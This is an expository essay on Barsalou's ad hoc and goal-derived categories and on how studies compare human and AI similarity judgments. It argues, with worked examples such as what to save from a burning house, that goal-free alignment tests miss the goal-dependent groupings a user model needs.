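# Testing AI user models on the ad hoc and goal-derived categories that similarity tests miss

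## What ad hoc categories are and what it means for an agent to model its user

An ad hoc category is a group of things that a person puts together on the spot because they all serve some goal. The usual example is things to save from a burning house. *Ad hoc categories*, by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983), lists children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket as members. Without a fire, people would rarely group these together, because the dog goes with other mammals, the stereo with electronics and the blanket with bedding. Barsalou's 2026 entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science replaces the stereo with family heirlooms and gives "invaluable" as the feature the members share.

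AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, run into such groupings constantly because people tend to state a goal without listing the members. But researchers who compare people with AI models usually ask both groups which things are similar, without specifying a goal. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent could list what its user would take from the burning house.

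### Categories that follow the world and categories that follow a goal

A taxonomic category is one such as birds or furniture, whose members share many features. Robins, pigeons and hawks all have wings, feathers and beaks, and people see them as a group without prompting. This works because certain features tend to occur together. An animal with feathers, for example, is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills. Psychologists call this tendency correlational structure. Taxonomic categories follow it, but the category of things to save in a fire does not. That category includes the family dog and the stereo but not a fox in the garden, even though the dog has far more in common with the fox.

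A goal-derived category is one whose members belong together because they serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that a person builds for the occasion and has not yet established in memory. Foods to eat on a diet is ad hoc for someone just starting a diet, who has to work out the members, but not for someone who has dieted for years and knows them by heart.

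Barsalou's working definition in 1983 was that ad hoc categories violate correlational structure and that most people do not usually think of them. The definition does not mention goals, and the eight categories in the first experiment included "nouns" and "things that could fall on your head" alongside "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". Barsalou used goals to explain why people see such sets as categories at all. Later work added the wider term "goal-derived" to cover categories that had become familiar and so were no longer ad hoc. Defining ad hoc categories by what "most people" think of also leaves out differences between people, which matter when modelling an individual. Familiarity depends on a person's own memory, so the same category can be ad hoc for one user and routine for another.

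Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be; a dog is a more typical mammal than a dolphin. In taxonomic categories, typicality goes along with family resemblance, an item's average similarity to the other members. Dogs resemble other mammals more than dolphins do. Goal-derived categories also have better and worse examples, but Barsalou found in experiments in the 1980s that closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in these categories and family resemblance did not. An ideal is a property that a member should have to serve the category's goal best, such as zero calories for diet foods. Very few foods have zero calories, but an ideal, unlike an average, can shape people's judgments even when no member reaches it.

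### How much the goal contributes

Barsalou also measured how much people need the goal to recognize the category. In the last experiment of the 1983 paper, participants tried to name the category that each set of items formed, either with or without a relevant context, and then rated how easy it had been to find. Context made almost no difference for taxonomic sets, which had mean ratings of 6.83 with it and 6.94 without. For ad hoc sets, the mean rating fell from 6.33 with context to 4.29 without. Random collections of items scored below 2 either way.

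Six judges then sorted the participants' labels to count how many categories people had found in the same items. Out of twelve labels for an ad hoc set, the judges counted slightly more than two distinct categories when participants had the context and nearly six when they did not.

Without the context, participants still offered a label for 83% of the ad hoc sets, and they found those sets easier than random ones. Removing the context mainly reduced their agreement on what the category was. Barsalou's encyclopedia entry therefore slightly overstates the early findings when it says people could perceive ad hoc categories only when a relevant goal made them salient.

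A plausible reason minds work this way is that, as Barsalou points out, it would be very distracting if every chair brought to mind emergency firewood, things that fit in the trunk of a car and things to prop a door open with. Such categories are better left out of mind until they are relevant to a current goal.

### How a person builds one

On the classic accounts, people learn taxonomic categories largely from the bottom up. They see one bird after another, for example, and pick up the features that birds share. An ad hoc category such as things to save from a burning house can hardly arise this way, since few people have been through several house fires. Barsalou proposed a top-down process in a 1991 chapter and restates it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A person making a plan calls up a frame, an outline of the activity with open slots (Barsalou calls them attributes).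 The frame for a trip has slots for the location, the transport and the things to pack. The person refines a slot by adding constraints, which a candidate has to meet, and optimisations, which it should meet as fully as possible. The refined slot then works as a concept, and whatever fits it makes up the category.

Barsalou's worked case is someone in Glasgow deciding where to go on holiday:

1. Planning the holiday activates the frame for a trip, with its location slot still empty.
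2. The person adds a constraint: the place must be reachable by train.
3. The person adds an optimisation: the journey should have as few stops as possible.
4. The refined slot picks out a set of candidates, here Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.
5. The person chooses Inverness and goes on to refine the other slots in the same way.

A small Highland city and three national capitals would be an odd cluster on most measures of similarity between places. They belong together only because they fill the same slot. The set also changes easily. If a traveller refuses to use the Channel Tunnel, Brussels and Paris drop out, though neither city has changed. The constraint and the optimisation seem to play different roles here. "By train" determines which places are included, while "as few stops as possible" has no cut-off and so ranks those that remain, much as an ideal does.

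The account still needs a way to generate candidates, and Barsalou had suggested a generate-and-test procedure in 1983. Someone who wants a restaurant from which to watch the sunset probably has no list of such places in memory, but does have familiar lists, such as local Indian restaurants and local seafood restaurants. They go through those and check each place for a western exposure, large windows and an unobstructed view. The concept they check against can be a familiar one with a property added (a desk with a large surface) or removed (a salad without dressing). It can also be built from properties alone, as when someone worried about fire looks for things that are flammable and near a heat source.

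These categories then connect the plan to actual objects. Someone planning a trip has a slot for things to pack and fills it with particular items, such as a shirt. Barsalou, in *Categories at the interface of cognition and action* (2021), adds that the values filling the slots must be coordinated. For instance, choosing Inverness over somewhere hotter affects which shirt to pack.

The frame account does not explain how a goal makes certain properties relevant. Barsalou called this perhaps one of the most difficult problems about ad hoc categories and expected the answer to come from a theory of problem solving. The 2026 entry still says that researchers know relatively little about ad hoc categories, and it lists computational models of how people construct them as work still to be done. The frame account therefore describes what an agent would need to represent about its user, namely the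 slots, constraints and optimisations that the user brings to a task, but it offers much less help with how the user arrives at them.

### How an ad hoc category becomes familiar

An ad hoc category can become well established with repeated use, as "things to sell at a garage sale" may after someone has held a few sales. In Barsalou's account, each use strengthens the links in memory between the category and its members, until the person can recall the members instead of having to generate and test candidates.

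Ross and Barsalou observed this change in an experiment that the 1983 paper described as work in progress. They adapted a procedure in which people study a list of items and then, without warning, estimate how many came from each category. People do this very well for taxonomic categories, apparently because each item automatically brings its category to mind. For ad hoc categories, their estimates showed no sensitivity to the actual numbers. After a week of repeatedly working with the ad hoc categories, participants did as well on them as on the taxonomic ones. The categories still violated correlational structure as much as before, so the only change was in how well they were established in memory.

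Some goal-derived categories become so common that a language has a single word for them. Barsalou's examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include buyer, merchandise and payment, which fill slots in the frame for buying. Another is food. Apples, salmon and baked goods come from separate taxonomic categories but belong together because people can eat them. Barsalou adds that the category takes a unique form for each individual, depending on the constraints in that person's eating habits. Even a category with an everyday name can therefore differ between users.

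### A second, broader use of "ad hoc"

Some researchers now apply the term to every concept. In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) suggested that the stability of concepts may be an illusion and that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it. They developed the idea in a 2015 chapter, *All concepts are ad hoc concepts*. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, illustrate it with the concept of a bird, which differs depending on whether someone is thinking about pets, flying animals or dietary restrictions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in the Psychonomic Society's *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, where she describes building momentary categories as how a brain processes signals from the start.

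Barsalou agrees that concepts vary with context, and he argued for this himself in the late 1980s, under names such as "context dependence" and "concept instability". In the encyclopedia entry, he objects to giving two phenomena one name. The first is that, to reach a goal, people form categories that violate correlational structure. The second is that the mental representation of any category, including birds, shifts from one occasion to the next.

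*Artefacts and Family Resemblance* quotes an example from Barsalou in which context changes the properties a concept brings to mind, without anyone forming a new category. The word "newspaper" on its own probably does not bring "flammable" to mind, but in the context of building a fire it probably does. If someone building a fire then went round the house collecting newspaper, pine cones and an old wicker basket, that collection would be an ad hoc category in the original sense.

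The boundary between the two is not sharp. In the 1983 labelling experiment, participants who had a context tended to tailor their labels even for taxonomic sets, writing "John's favorite fruit" where others wrote "fruit". *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, a reply to Casasanto and Lupyan, offers a compromise in which stored concepts are fairly stable and only the versions people call up on a given occasion depend on context. Whichever side is right, Barsalou's narrower sense is the useful one for testing AI systems. If every concept counted as ad hoc, testing a model on robins and hawks would count as testing ad hoc categories, and there would be no separate name for the groupings that such a test misses.

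### User models and construal

A user model is whatever an AI agent represents about a particular person and uses to predict or serve them. It can be explicit, such as a stored note that the user is vegetarian. It can also be implicit, when the agent's behaviour changes with what it has seen of the user but nobody could identify where that information is stored.

A user model may or may not include the user's construal of a situation, which is how they interpret it, including which things they count as the same kind of thing. *Are Sensory-Motor Relationships Encoded ad hoc or by Default?* has a good example, based on Barsalou's work. A diner sees someone coming into the restaurant and wants to hide. The newspaper and the menu now belong in the same category because either can cover the diner's face, while the fork can't. A minute earlier, the diner would have grouped the menu with the fork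 as part of the table setting. Construal differs from preference, since a diner can see that both the newspaper and the menu would work and still prefer to pick up the menu.

Suppose a user who is going to Inverness for four days tells an assistant to "pack what I need", or to list it if the assistant can't pack. The items will be of different kinds. Barsalou's suitcase example includes a shirt, a toothbrush and a book, which are clothing, a toiletry and something to read. Knowing that shirts resemble jumpers would not help the assistant much in choosing such a mix.

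A generic list would cover many of the user's needs, because nearly everyone packs a toothbrush, but it would miss the differences between users. One may think of what they need as whatever they could not replace on arrival, such as prescription tablets, spare glasses or a child's stuffed rabbit. Another, on the same train with the same size of suitcase, may mean whatever lets them keep working if the journey goes wrong, such as a laptop, a charger and some sandwiches. If the assistant has the first user's grouping right, it can also judge objects they have never discussed. It will include the hearing-aid batteries and leave out the umbrella, which any shop in Inverness will sell. An assistant that has only memorised what this user packed last time has no basis for deciding about either.

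## How similarity and categorisation tests compare people with AI models

To compare people with AI models, researchers collect similarity judgments from both, such as how much a shirt resembles a jumper, without stating a goal. They then calculate how closely the two sets of judgments agree. This goal-free similarity test measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same items in the same way.

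### Three ways to ask how alike things are

The most direct way to measure perceived similarity is pairwise rating. Each participant rates how similar two items are, for instance from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). The researchers average the ratings across participants and enter them in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item.

A model could rate the pairs too, but researchers can also compute its answer from its embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an item inside a model, and one can picture it as an arrow. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, give the example of "cat" and "kitten", whose arrows point in similar directions, while the arrow for "truck" points somewhere very different. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way:

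$$\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_j\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows makes the score depend only on their directions. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

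Rating objects in pairs quickly becomes laborious as the set grows. A set of 96 objects has 4,560 pairs, and a set of 1,854 has about 1.7 million. Someone who rates pairs one by one over several sessions may also change their criteria along the way, as Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) point out in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*.

In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three items, decides which two are most similar, and picks the remaining one as the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) illustrates the task with a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third item gives a little context for comparing the other two. The suit and the car may seem most similar when the third item is a flamingo, because people make both, but if a tie replaces the flamingo, the car is probably the odd one out.

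Researchers can put the same question to a model in words. Alternatively, they can take the similarity of each pair from the model's embeddings and treat the closest pair as its choice. To turn the similarities into probabilities, they use the softmax rule:

$$P(\{a,b\}\mid\{i,j,k\})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

Here $S_{ab}$ is the similarity between $a$ and $b$, either the cosine or the plain dot product, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the rule favours the closest pair. Suppose a model's similarities are 0.80 for dog and fox, 0.20 for dog and stereo, and 0.10 for fox and stereo. The probability of pairing the dog with the fox is 49% with $\tau=1$ and 99.7% with $\tau=0.1$. The stereo is the most likely odd one out in both cases.

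Researchers can measure the similarity of two objects over many triplets as the share of trials in which people kept them together, whatever the third object was, as *From photos to sketches* does. They can also use the choices to fit an embedding. They give each object a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions and adjust the weights until a choice rule like the one above predicts what people picked. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used weights that were mostly zero and never negative, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret, and arrived at 49 dimensions.

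The third procedure is spatial arrangement. Mur and colleagues had sixteen volunteers arrange 96 photographs of faces, bodies, animals and other objects on a computer screen:

1. The participant drags all the photographs into a circular arena, placing similar objects close together and dissimilar ones further apart.
2. The software records the distance between every two photographs.
3. It then picks out a smaller set for which its estimates are least reliable, often objects that ended up very close together, and the participant spreads these over the whole arena.
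4. After an hour of such rounds, the software rescales the distances so that they are comparable and averages them into one dissimilarity for each of the 4,560 pairs.

People drag images around a screen over repeated rounds, which lets them express relations that would not all fit in one flat arrangement. They can put a carrot near a stop sign in one round for its colour, and near a hand in another because both are natural. Models don't have to arrange anything, because their embeddings of the same images can be compared with people's arrangements. For example, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision models' embeddings with existing arrangements of two sets of images, one of 118 and one of 144, each arranged by 20 people.

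### Comparing two matrices

Each of these procedures can end in a similarity matrix for people and another for the model. Representational similarity analysis takes the entries above the diagonal of each matrix, so that every pair counts once, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{alignment}=\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{upper}(S^{\text{people}}),\ \text{upper}(S^{\text{model}})\big)$$

Because it compares relations between items, the method works even if one matrix comes from screen distances and the other from lists of a thousand numbers. Here is a made-up comparison with four items from the previous section:

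| Pair | People's rating (0–10) | Model's cosine | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, fox | 8 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| stereo, blanket | 4 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, blanket | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| fox, blanket | 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| dog, stereo | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| fox, stereo | 0 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the ranks and so avoids assuming that a step on the rating scale equals a fixed step in cosine. Two pairs differ by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2, and with six pairs

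$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\,(6^2-1)}=1-\frac{12}{210}\approx 0.94.$$

Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, is 0.97, so this model would look very human-like. But the pair of dog and stereo is near the bottom of both columns, even though someone deciding what to carry out of a fire would group the two together.

People also disagree with one another, so a model's score should be compared with a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how consistent the human answers are. On the odd-one-out task, random guessing is right a third of the time. In the largest collection of human judgments, the ceiling is about 67%, so a model that scored 62% would be close to the maximum.

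### How closely language models match people

That collection uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes both the database and the human judgments. The judgments come from 12,340 online workers, who earned ten cents for every twenty triplets. After quality checks, 4.7 million answers remained, only about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

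In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same number of triplets. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 short descriptions of the objects and asked it to name the odd one out and explain its choice. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), the photographs. The researchers derived an embedding from each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions, to match the 66 that earlier work had found for people.

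The embeddings predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. Each embedding came from the same source as the choices it predicted, so these figures show that the models and people each chose in an orderly way that a few dozen dimensions can capture, but not that the models chose as people did.

Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, which the models largely lacked. The models had narrower semantic dimensions, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. In one of the triplets that Du and colleagues examined, people based their choice on the colour red, and the language model based its choice on whether things were protective.

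Both models are now old, but another finding is about the method and probably still holds. Du and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2-VL, both by asking them for the odd one out and by computing cosines from their internal features. The similarity matrices from the two methods correlated at only 0.55 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen. Qwen's match with people was 0.70 when the researchers asked it and 0.42 when they used cosines (for Llama, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49). Qwen's features came from the part of the model that processes images, so the cosines left out whatever the language part contributed. Even so, the similarity structure researchers find in a model depends on the method they use. For an agent that acts on what it is asked, answers to questions seem more relevant than cosines.

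### What brings models closer to people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for model features that predict a better match with people. They tested 77 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. This is a variant of the triplet task, and the human data came from the odd-one-out version.

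The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional embedding and then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human one as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes alignment. The score is the share of the variation in the human embedding that the fitted model embedding accounts for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error left after fitting}}{\text{total squared variation in the human embedding}}$$

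Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Larger models also matched people better when Studdiford and colleagues considered size alone (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), but the number of parameters was not a significant predictor once they accounted for other features, such as the width of the model's layers. Training on images did not help either. In the combined analysis, it was associated with slightly lower alignment, though the sample included few such models. These results are correlational, and instruction-tuned models might match people better partly because they are better at doing the task as asked. The researchers' method could not easily separate this from a difference in what the models represent.

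Across the open models, alignment correlated with benchmark results, from 0.36 for a test of multi-step reasoning to 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks. But the alignment score is hard to treat as a measure of general ability. GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than most of the other models, had lower alignment than some open models with much worse benchmark results. fastText, a small, older system that assigns each word one fixed embedding, scored notably high, so a good deal of what people say about the similarity of common objects must be recoverable from which words tend to appear together in text.

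Researchers can also train models directly to match people's choices. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with a vision model called SigLIP, whose choices agreed with people's on 44.2% of the THINGS triplets. They learned a transformation of its embeddings that raised this to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the adjusted model to label ten million new triplets of photographs, and fine-tuned (further trained) other vision models to reproduce the probabilities it gave for each pair.

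To test the result, they collected a new set of human judgments called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets had three objects from different categories, some had three from one category, and some had two from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which models chose the same odd one out as the majority of people:

| Type of triplet | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
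|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| One category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Fine-tuning helped most with broad distinctions. Before it, one model's embeddings put lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds; afterwards, they put lizards near other animals. The models' uncertainty also tracked people's response times more closely, with the correlation on the broad triplets rising from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested without fine-tuning, did about as well as the better vision models had before fine-tuning.

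In the first row, the fine-tuned models agree with people more than people agree with each other. This is possible because five people judged each triplet and the model only had to match the majority, whereas the human figure compares each person with the majority of the other four. A model that has learned the typical answer will give it more often than most individuals do. That is a real achievement, but a limited one for a user model, because a model can exceed the level of agreement between people without matching any particular person well. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary systematically across individuals and cultures.

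### Tests based on categories

Other tests measure categorisation instead of similarity, although the two overlap. Du and colleagues, for instance, used each object's position in an embedding to predict which of 18 broad categories it belonged to. The predictions were correct 83% of the time for ChatGPT-3.5's embedding, 78% for Gemini's and 87% for the human one.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used older and more careful human data. The team digitised three classic sets of norms, two by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch from 1973 and 1975 and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg from 1978, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The norms record how typical each item is of its category, as well as whether it belongs. For example, an orange is a much more typical fruit than a squash.

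Shani and colleagues use furniture, birds, fruit and clothing as examples, and describe Rosch's early set as common semantic categories. These are established categories with everyday names. Furniture and clothing depend partly on what people use them for, but a participant can rate a chair as furniture without having a particular plan in mind. A model's good agreement with these norms is therefore evidence only about taxonomic categories.

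For the membership test, the researchers took embeddings from more than 40 language models and used an algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured the overlap between clusters and categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with their fixed input embeddings and about 0.55 at whichever layer did best. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and even word embeddings that predate large language models were competitive.

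The models did much worse on typicality, and for most of them the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. This conclusion may be too broad, because the main typicality result uses the fixed input embeddings, before the model has processed any context. The researchers also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings they could not access. A model might well rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin if asked directly. Low correlations in the embeddings do not rule this out, given how far the two methods diverged for Qwen.

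Still, the contrast between the two results is useful for testing user models, because an assistant could sort objects into the right groups but poorly predict which members of each group people consider the best examples. A grouping score alone would not reveal this.

### What a high score is evidence of

A model that does well on these tests has learned a lot about how people in general relate common objects. It will usually put a lizard with other animals, and it may be less certain where people hesitate. This knowledge carries over to other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their vision models one labelled example per class to learn from, fine-tuning on similarity improved 32 of 40 results.

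Some of what the tests pick up relates to what people value. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 human dimensions behind the THINGS judgments, including "valuable or precious" as well as "animal-related" and "textile". The "valuable or precious" dimension is close to Barsalou's "invaluable" for things to save from a fire. But it summarises the answers of thousands of people who were not thinking about a fire, and it doesn't capture the value of a blanket that one particular family would go back for.

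The instructions deliberately leave open what should count as similar. Mur and colleagues told their volunteers, "Please arrange these objects according to their similarity," and named no properties because they wanted to see which ones people would use spontaneously. *From photos to sketches* gave no strategy either, to minimise bias from the experimenter. Du and colleagues told Gemini, "you are not given additional constraints as to the strategy you should use". Participants in the Levels study saw explanations of several possible choices, which made clear that they could go by meaning or by appearance.

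Leaving the criterion open is sensible for research on how people see objects by default, but an answer then doesn't show which criterion the person used. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* describes a triplet in which people paired two objects because both pictures were very red, although they could have paired two string-like objects instead. Someone who picked the red pair may also have noticed the string-like pair but found it less striking. The paper suggests also asking people to group objects by a specific attribute, such as size or colour.

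Some experiments tell participants which criterion to use. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* had one group of 21 students choose the item that looked different and another group of 21 choose the one that was conceptually different, and built a separate matrix for each group. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used three versions of the task, in which people judged 190 kinds of object by appearance, by concept or by the context in which they would find them.

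The conceptual version comes closest to asking about a goal, since it suggested that participants think about what each item is used for and how they would interact with it. But this is about ordinary use, so someone considering a newspaper will probably think of reading it. They have no reason to pair it with a restaurant menu, as the diner who wanted something to hide behind did.

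## Why judgments made without a goal leave goal-derived groupings out

A goal-free similarity test can give the same score to two agents that would behave very differently in a fire, and more questions of the same kind won't separate them. To see why, suppose that people judge how similar two items are by adding up the features the items share, with some features counting for more than others:

$$s(i,j\mid g)=\sum_k w(g,k)\,x(i,k)\,x(j,k)$$

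Here $x(i,k)$ is 1 if item $i$ has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w(g,k)$ is how much feature $k$ counts for someone with the goal $g$. Someone with no particular goal uses a default set of weights. People's judgments are more complicated than this, but this simple model is enough for the argument.

### Two agents with the same score

A dog, a photo album and a phone book can be described by three features: animal, printed matter and irreplaceable. With the features in that order, the dog is (1, 0, 1), the album is (0, 1, 1) and the phone book is (0, 1, 0). If the default weights are (4, 4, 1), the kind of item matters much more than whether it can be replaced. In a fire, only the last feature matters, and the weights become (0, 0, 1).

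| Pair | What they share | Similarity by default | Similarity in a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, photo album | irreplaceable | 1 | 1 |
| photo album, phone book | printed matter | 4 | 0 |
| dog, phone book | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Without a goal, the album and the phone book are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. In the fire, the dog and the album are the closest pair, so the phone book is the odd one out. The grouping changes because there is no longer a reason to pair the album with the phone book, even though the dog and the album are no more similar than before.

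Suppose that agent A always uses the weights (4, 4, 1), while agent B uses them by default but switches to (0, 0, 1) when the house is on fire. On a goal-free test the two have the same weights, so both pick the dog and they agree on every other triplet. Any score computed from those answers, such as accuracy, correlation with human ratings or the fit of an embedding, will be the same for both, even if researchers run all 1.06 billion possible triplets of the THINGS objects. But if the house were on fire and each agent had to leave behind the item it judged the odd one out, A would leave the dog.

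An agent can also have wrong information about the items themselves. Agent C has the right weights for both situations but lists the album as replaceable and the phone book as irreplaceable. It still picks the dog on the goal-free triplet, because being printed matter outweighs every other feature there. In the fire it saves the dog and the phone book. A large enough goal-free test could catch this mistake, since irreplaceability has a small default weight and would decide some triplets in which the items have little else in common. If the default weight were zero, no goal-free triplet would reveal the mistake. The "valuable or precious" dimension in the THINGS judgments suggests that some features that matter for goals have a default weight, but whether a particular blanket was a grandmother's probably has none.

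This does not show that agents like A are common. A language model that has learned from human writing how people compare objects has also been trained on a good deal of writing about house fires, so skill at comparing objects and skill at handling the fire case may well go together. If they do, a high score on a goal-free test would be some evidence that the model can also handle the fire case. But establishing this connection requires testing agents with the goal, which goal-free tests don't do.

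### Where the weights come from

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the underlying point in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". One of his arguments is a piece of counting. It seems natural to say that two things are more alike the more properties they share. Suppose, though, that every class of things counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that class. Among $n$ things, a class that contains both $a$ and $b$ can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$, so $a$ and $b$ share

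$$2^{\,n-2}$$

properties, and so does every other pair. With only the dog, the album and the phone book in the world, each pair shares exactly two properties: belonging to the class of those two things, and belonging to the class of all three. There is no odd one out until someone decides that certain properties matter more.

Goodman considered this repair and thought it couldn't provide a fixed measure, because importance varies "with every shift of context and interest". In his example of baggage at an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the bags' shape, colour and material, while the pilot cares more about their weight and a passenger about their destination and owner. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and when.

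He also describes three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red liquid. The two colourless ones look most alike, but the first holds water and the second hydrochloric acid. The red one holds water with a drop of vegetable dye. As in the fire example, the goal changes the grouping. Goodman is thirsty, so he would group the plain water with the red water rather than with the acid it resembles.

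Goodman went further and argued that once people say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that the dog and the album are similar in being irreplaceable just means that both are irreplaceable. But he allowed that laboratory measurements could be useful. If several methods of comparing sensory qualities, such as hues, give much the same map, then closeness on the map is a fair standard measure of similarity in the general context of those experiments. One can likewise read a goal-free test as measuring similarity in one context, that of a person looking at pictures with no particular goal.

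The psychologist Amos Tversky turned the weighting of features into a formal theory. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features and subtracted the features that only one object has from those that both have:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how salient a set of features is. The nonnegative constants $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the shared features and the features unique to each object count. If $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=0$, and the salience of a set is the sum of the salience of its members, the formula becomes the weighted sum of shared features used above.

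In the fire example, the odd one out still changes from the dog to the phone book when we count the features that differ. With $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$ and the default weights, the album and the phone book score 3.5, the dog and the album −3, and the dog and the phone book −4.5. With the fire weights, the dog and the album score 1, and the other two pairs score −0.5 each.

In Tversky's theory, a task can affect a judgment in two ways. A person knows a great deal about any familiar object, including its appearance, its function and its relations to other things, but selects only a few relevant features for a given task. The context also affects how salient those features are. The weighted sum combines both steps, because a feature that isn't selected has a weight of zero.

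Other psychologists represented objects as points in a space, with similar objects close together, and weights work there as well. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, credit Robert Nosofsky with showing in 1986 that such a space can match human judgments very well if each dimension is rescaled by a weight specific to the context. They built a version of this for vision models, in which the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ given a context image $c$ is

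$$s(i,j\mid c)=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j$$

The $\tilde{x}$ are the images' embeddings after a learned adjustment, and a small network produces the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ has weights only on its diagonal, this is again the weighted sum, with the context image in place of the goal. The full matrix is more flexible because it can weight any direction in the embedding space. Born and colleagues point out that human attention seems restricted to certain predetermined dimensions.

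### The case for similarity as something orderly

When a researcher doesn't specify how things should be similar, people's judgments still agree enough to give goal-free tests a useful noise ceiling. If "similar" were only a blank to be filled in, we would expect them to disagree wildly. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took Goodman's criticism seriously but used such evidence to defend similarity as a scientific concept.

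They first considered two reasons a sceptic might doubt the agreement. The features that come naturally to participants also come naturally to the experimenters who choose the items, and this "hidden contract" could make similarity look more stable than it is. Researchers may also study only settings where their ideas about the relevant features are likely to hold. Both worries apply to goal-free comparisons of people and AI models, where everyone involved may share an unstated idea of what an ordinary comparison is.

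Medin and colleagues mainly reply that comparing two things largely determines the respects in which people judge them similar. Someone who compares England with the United States can't call up everything they know about both. They may think of football for England and then check whether it applies to the United States, which they might not otherwise have associated with it. Medin and colleagues borrow an example from Shanon in which several aunts look at a newborn nephew and each sees features of a different ancestor. The features an aunt sees depend on which other face she compares the baby's with, but her answer follows from that comparison. In Medin and colleagues' own experiments, the features people saw in a figure also depended on the figure beside it.

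They also argued that Goodman had missed what similarity is for. Someone who notices that an unfamiliar snake looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake has a reason to be careful. The resemblance is useful because it combines many properties, including some the person couldn't name, and so supports a guess about other properties. Goodman's analysis replaces "similar" with a single shared property, so it doesn't cover how people combine several properties into one judgment.

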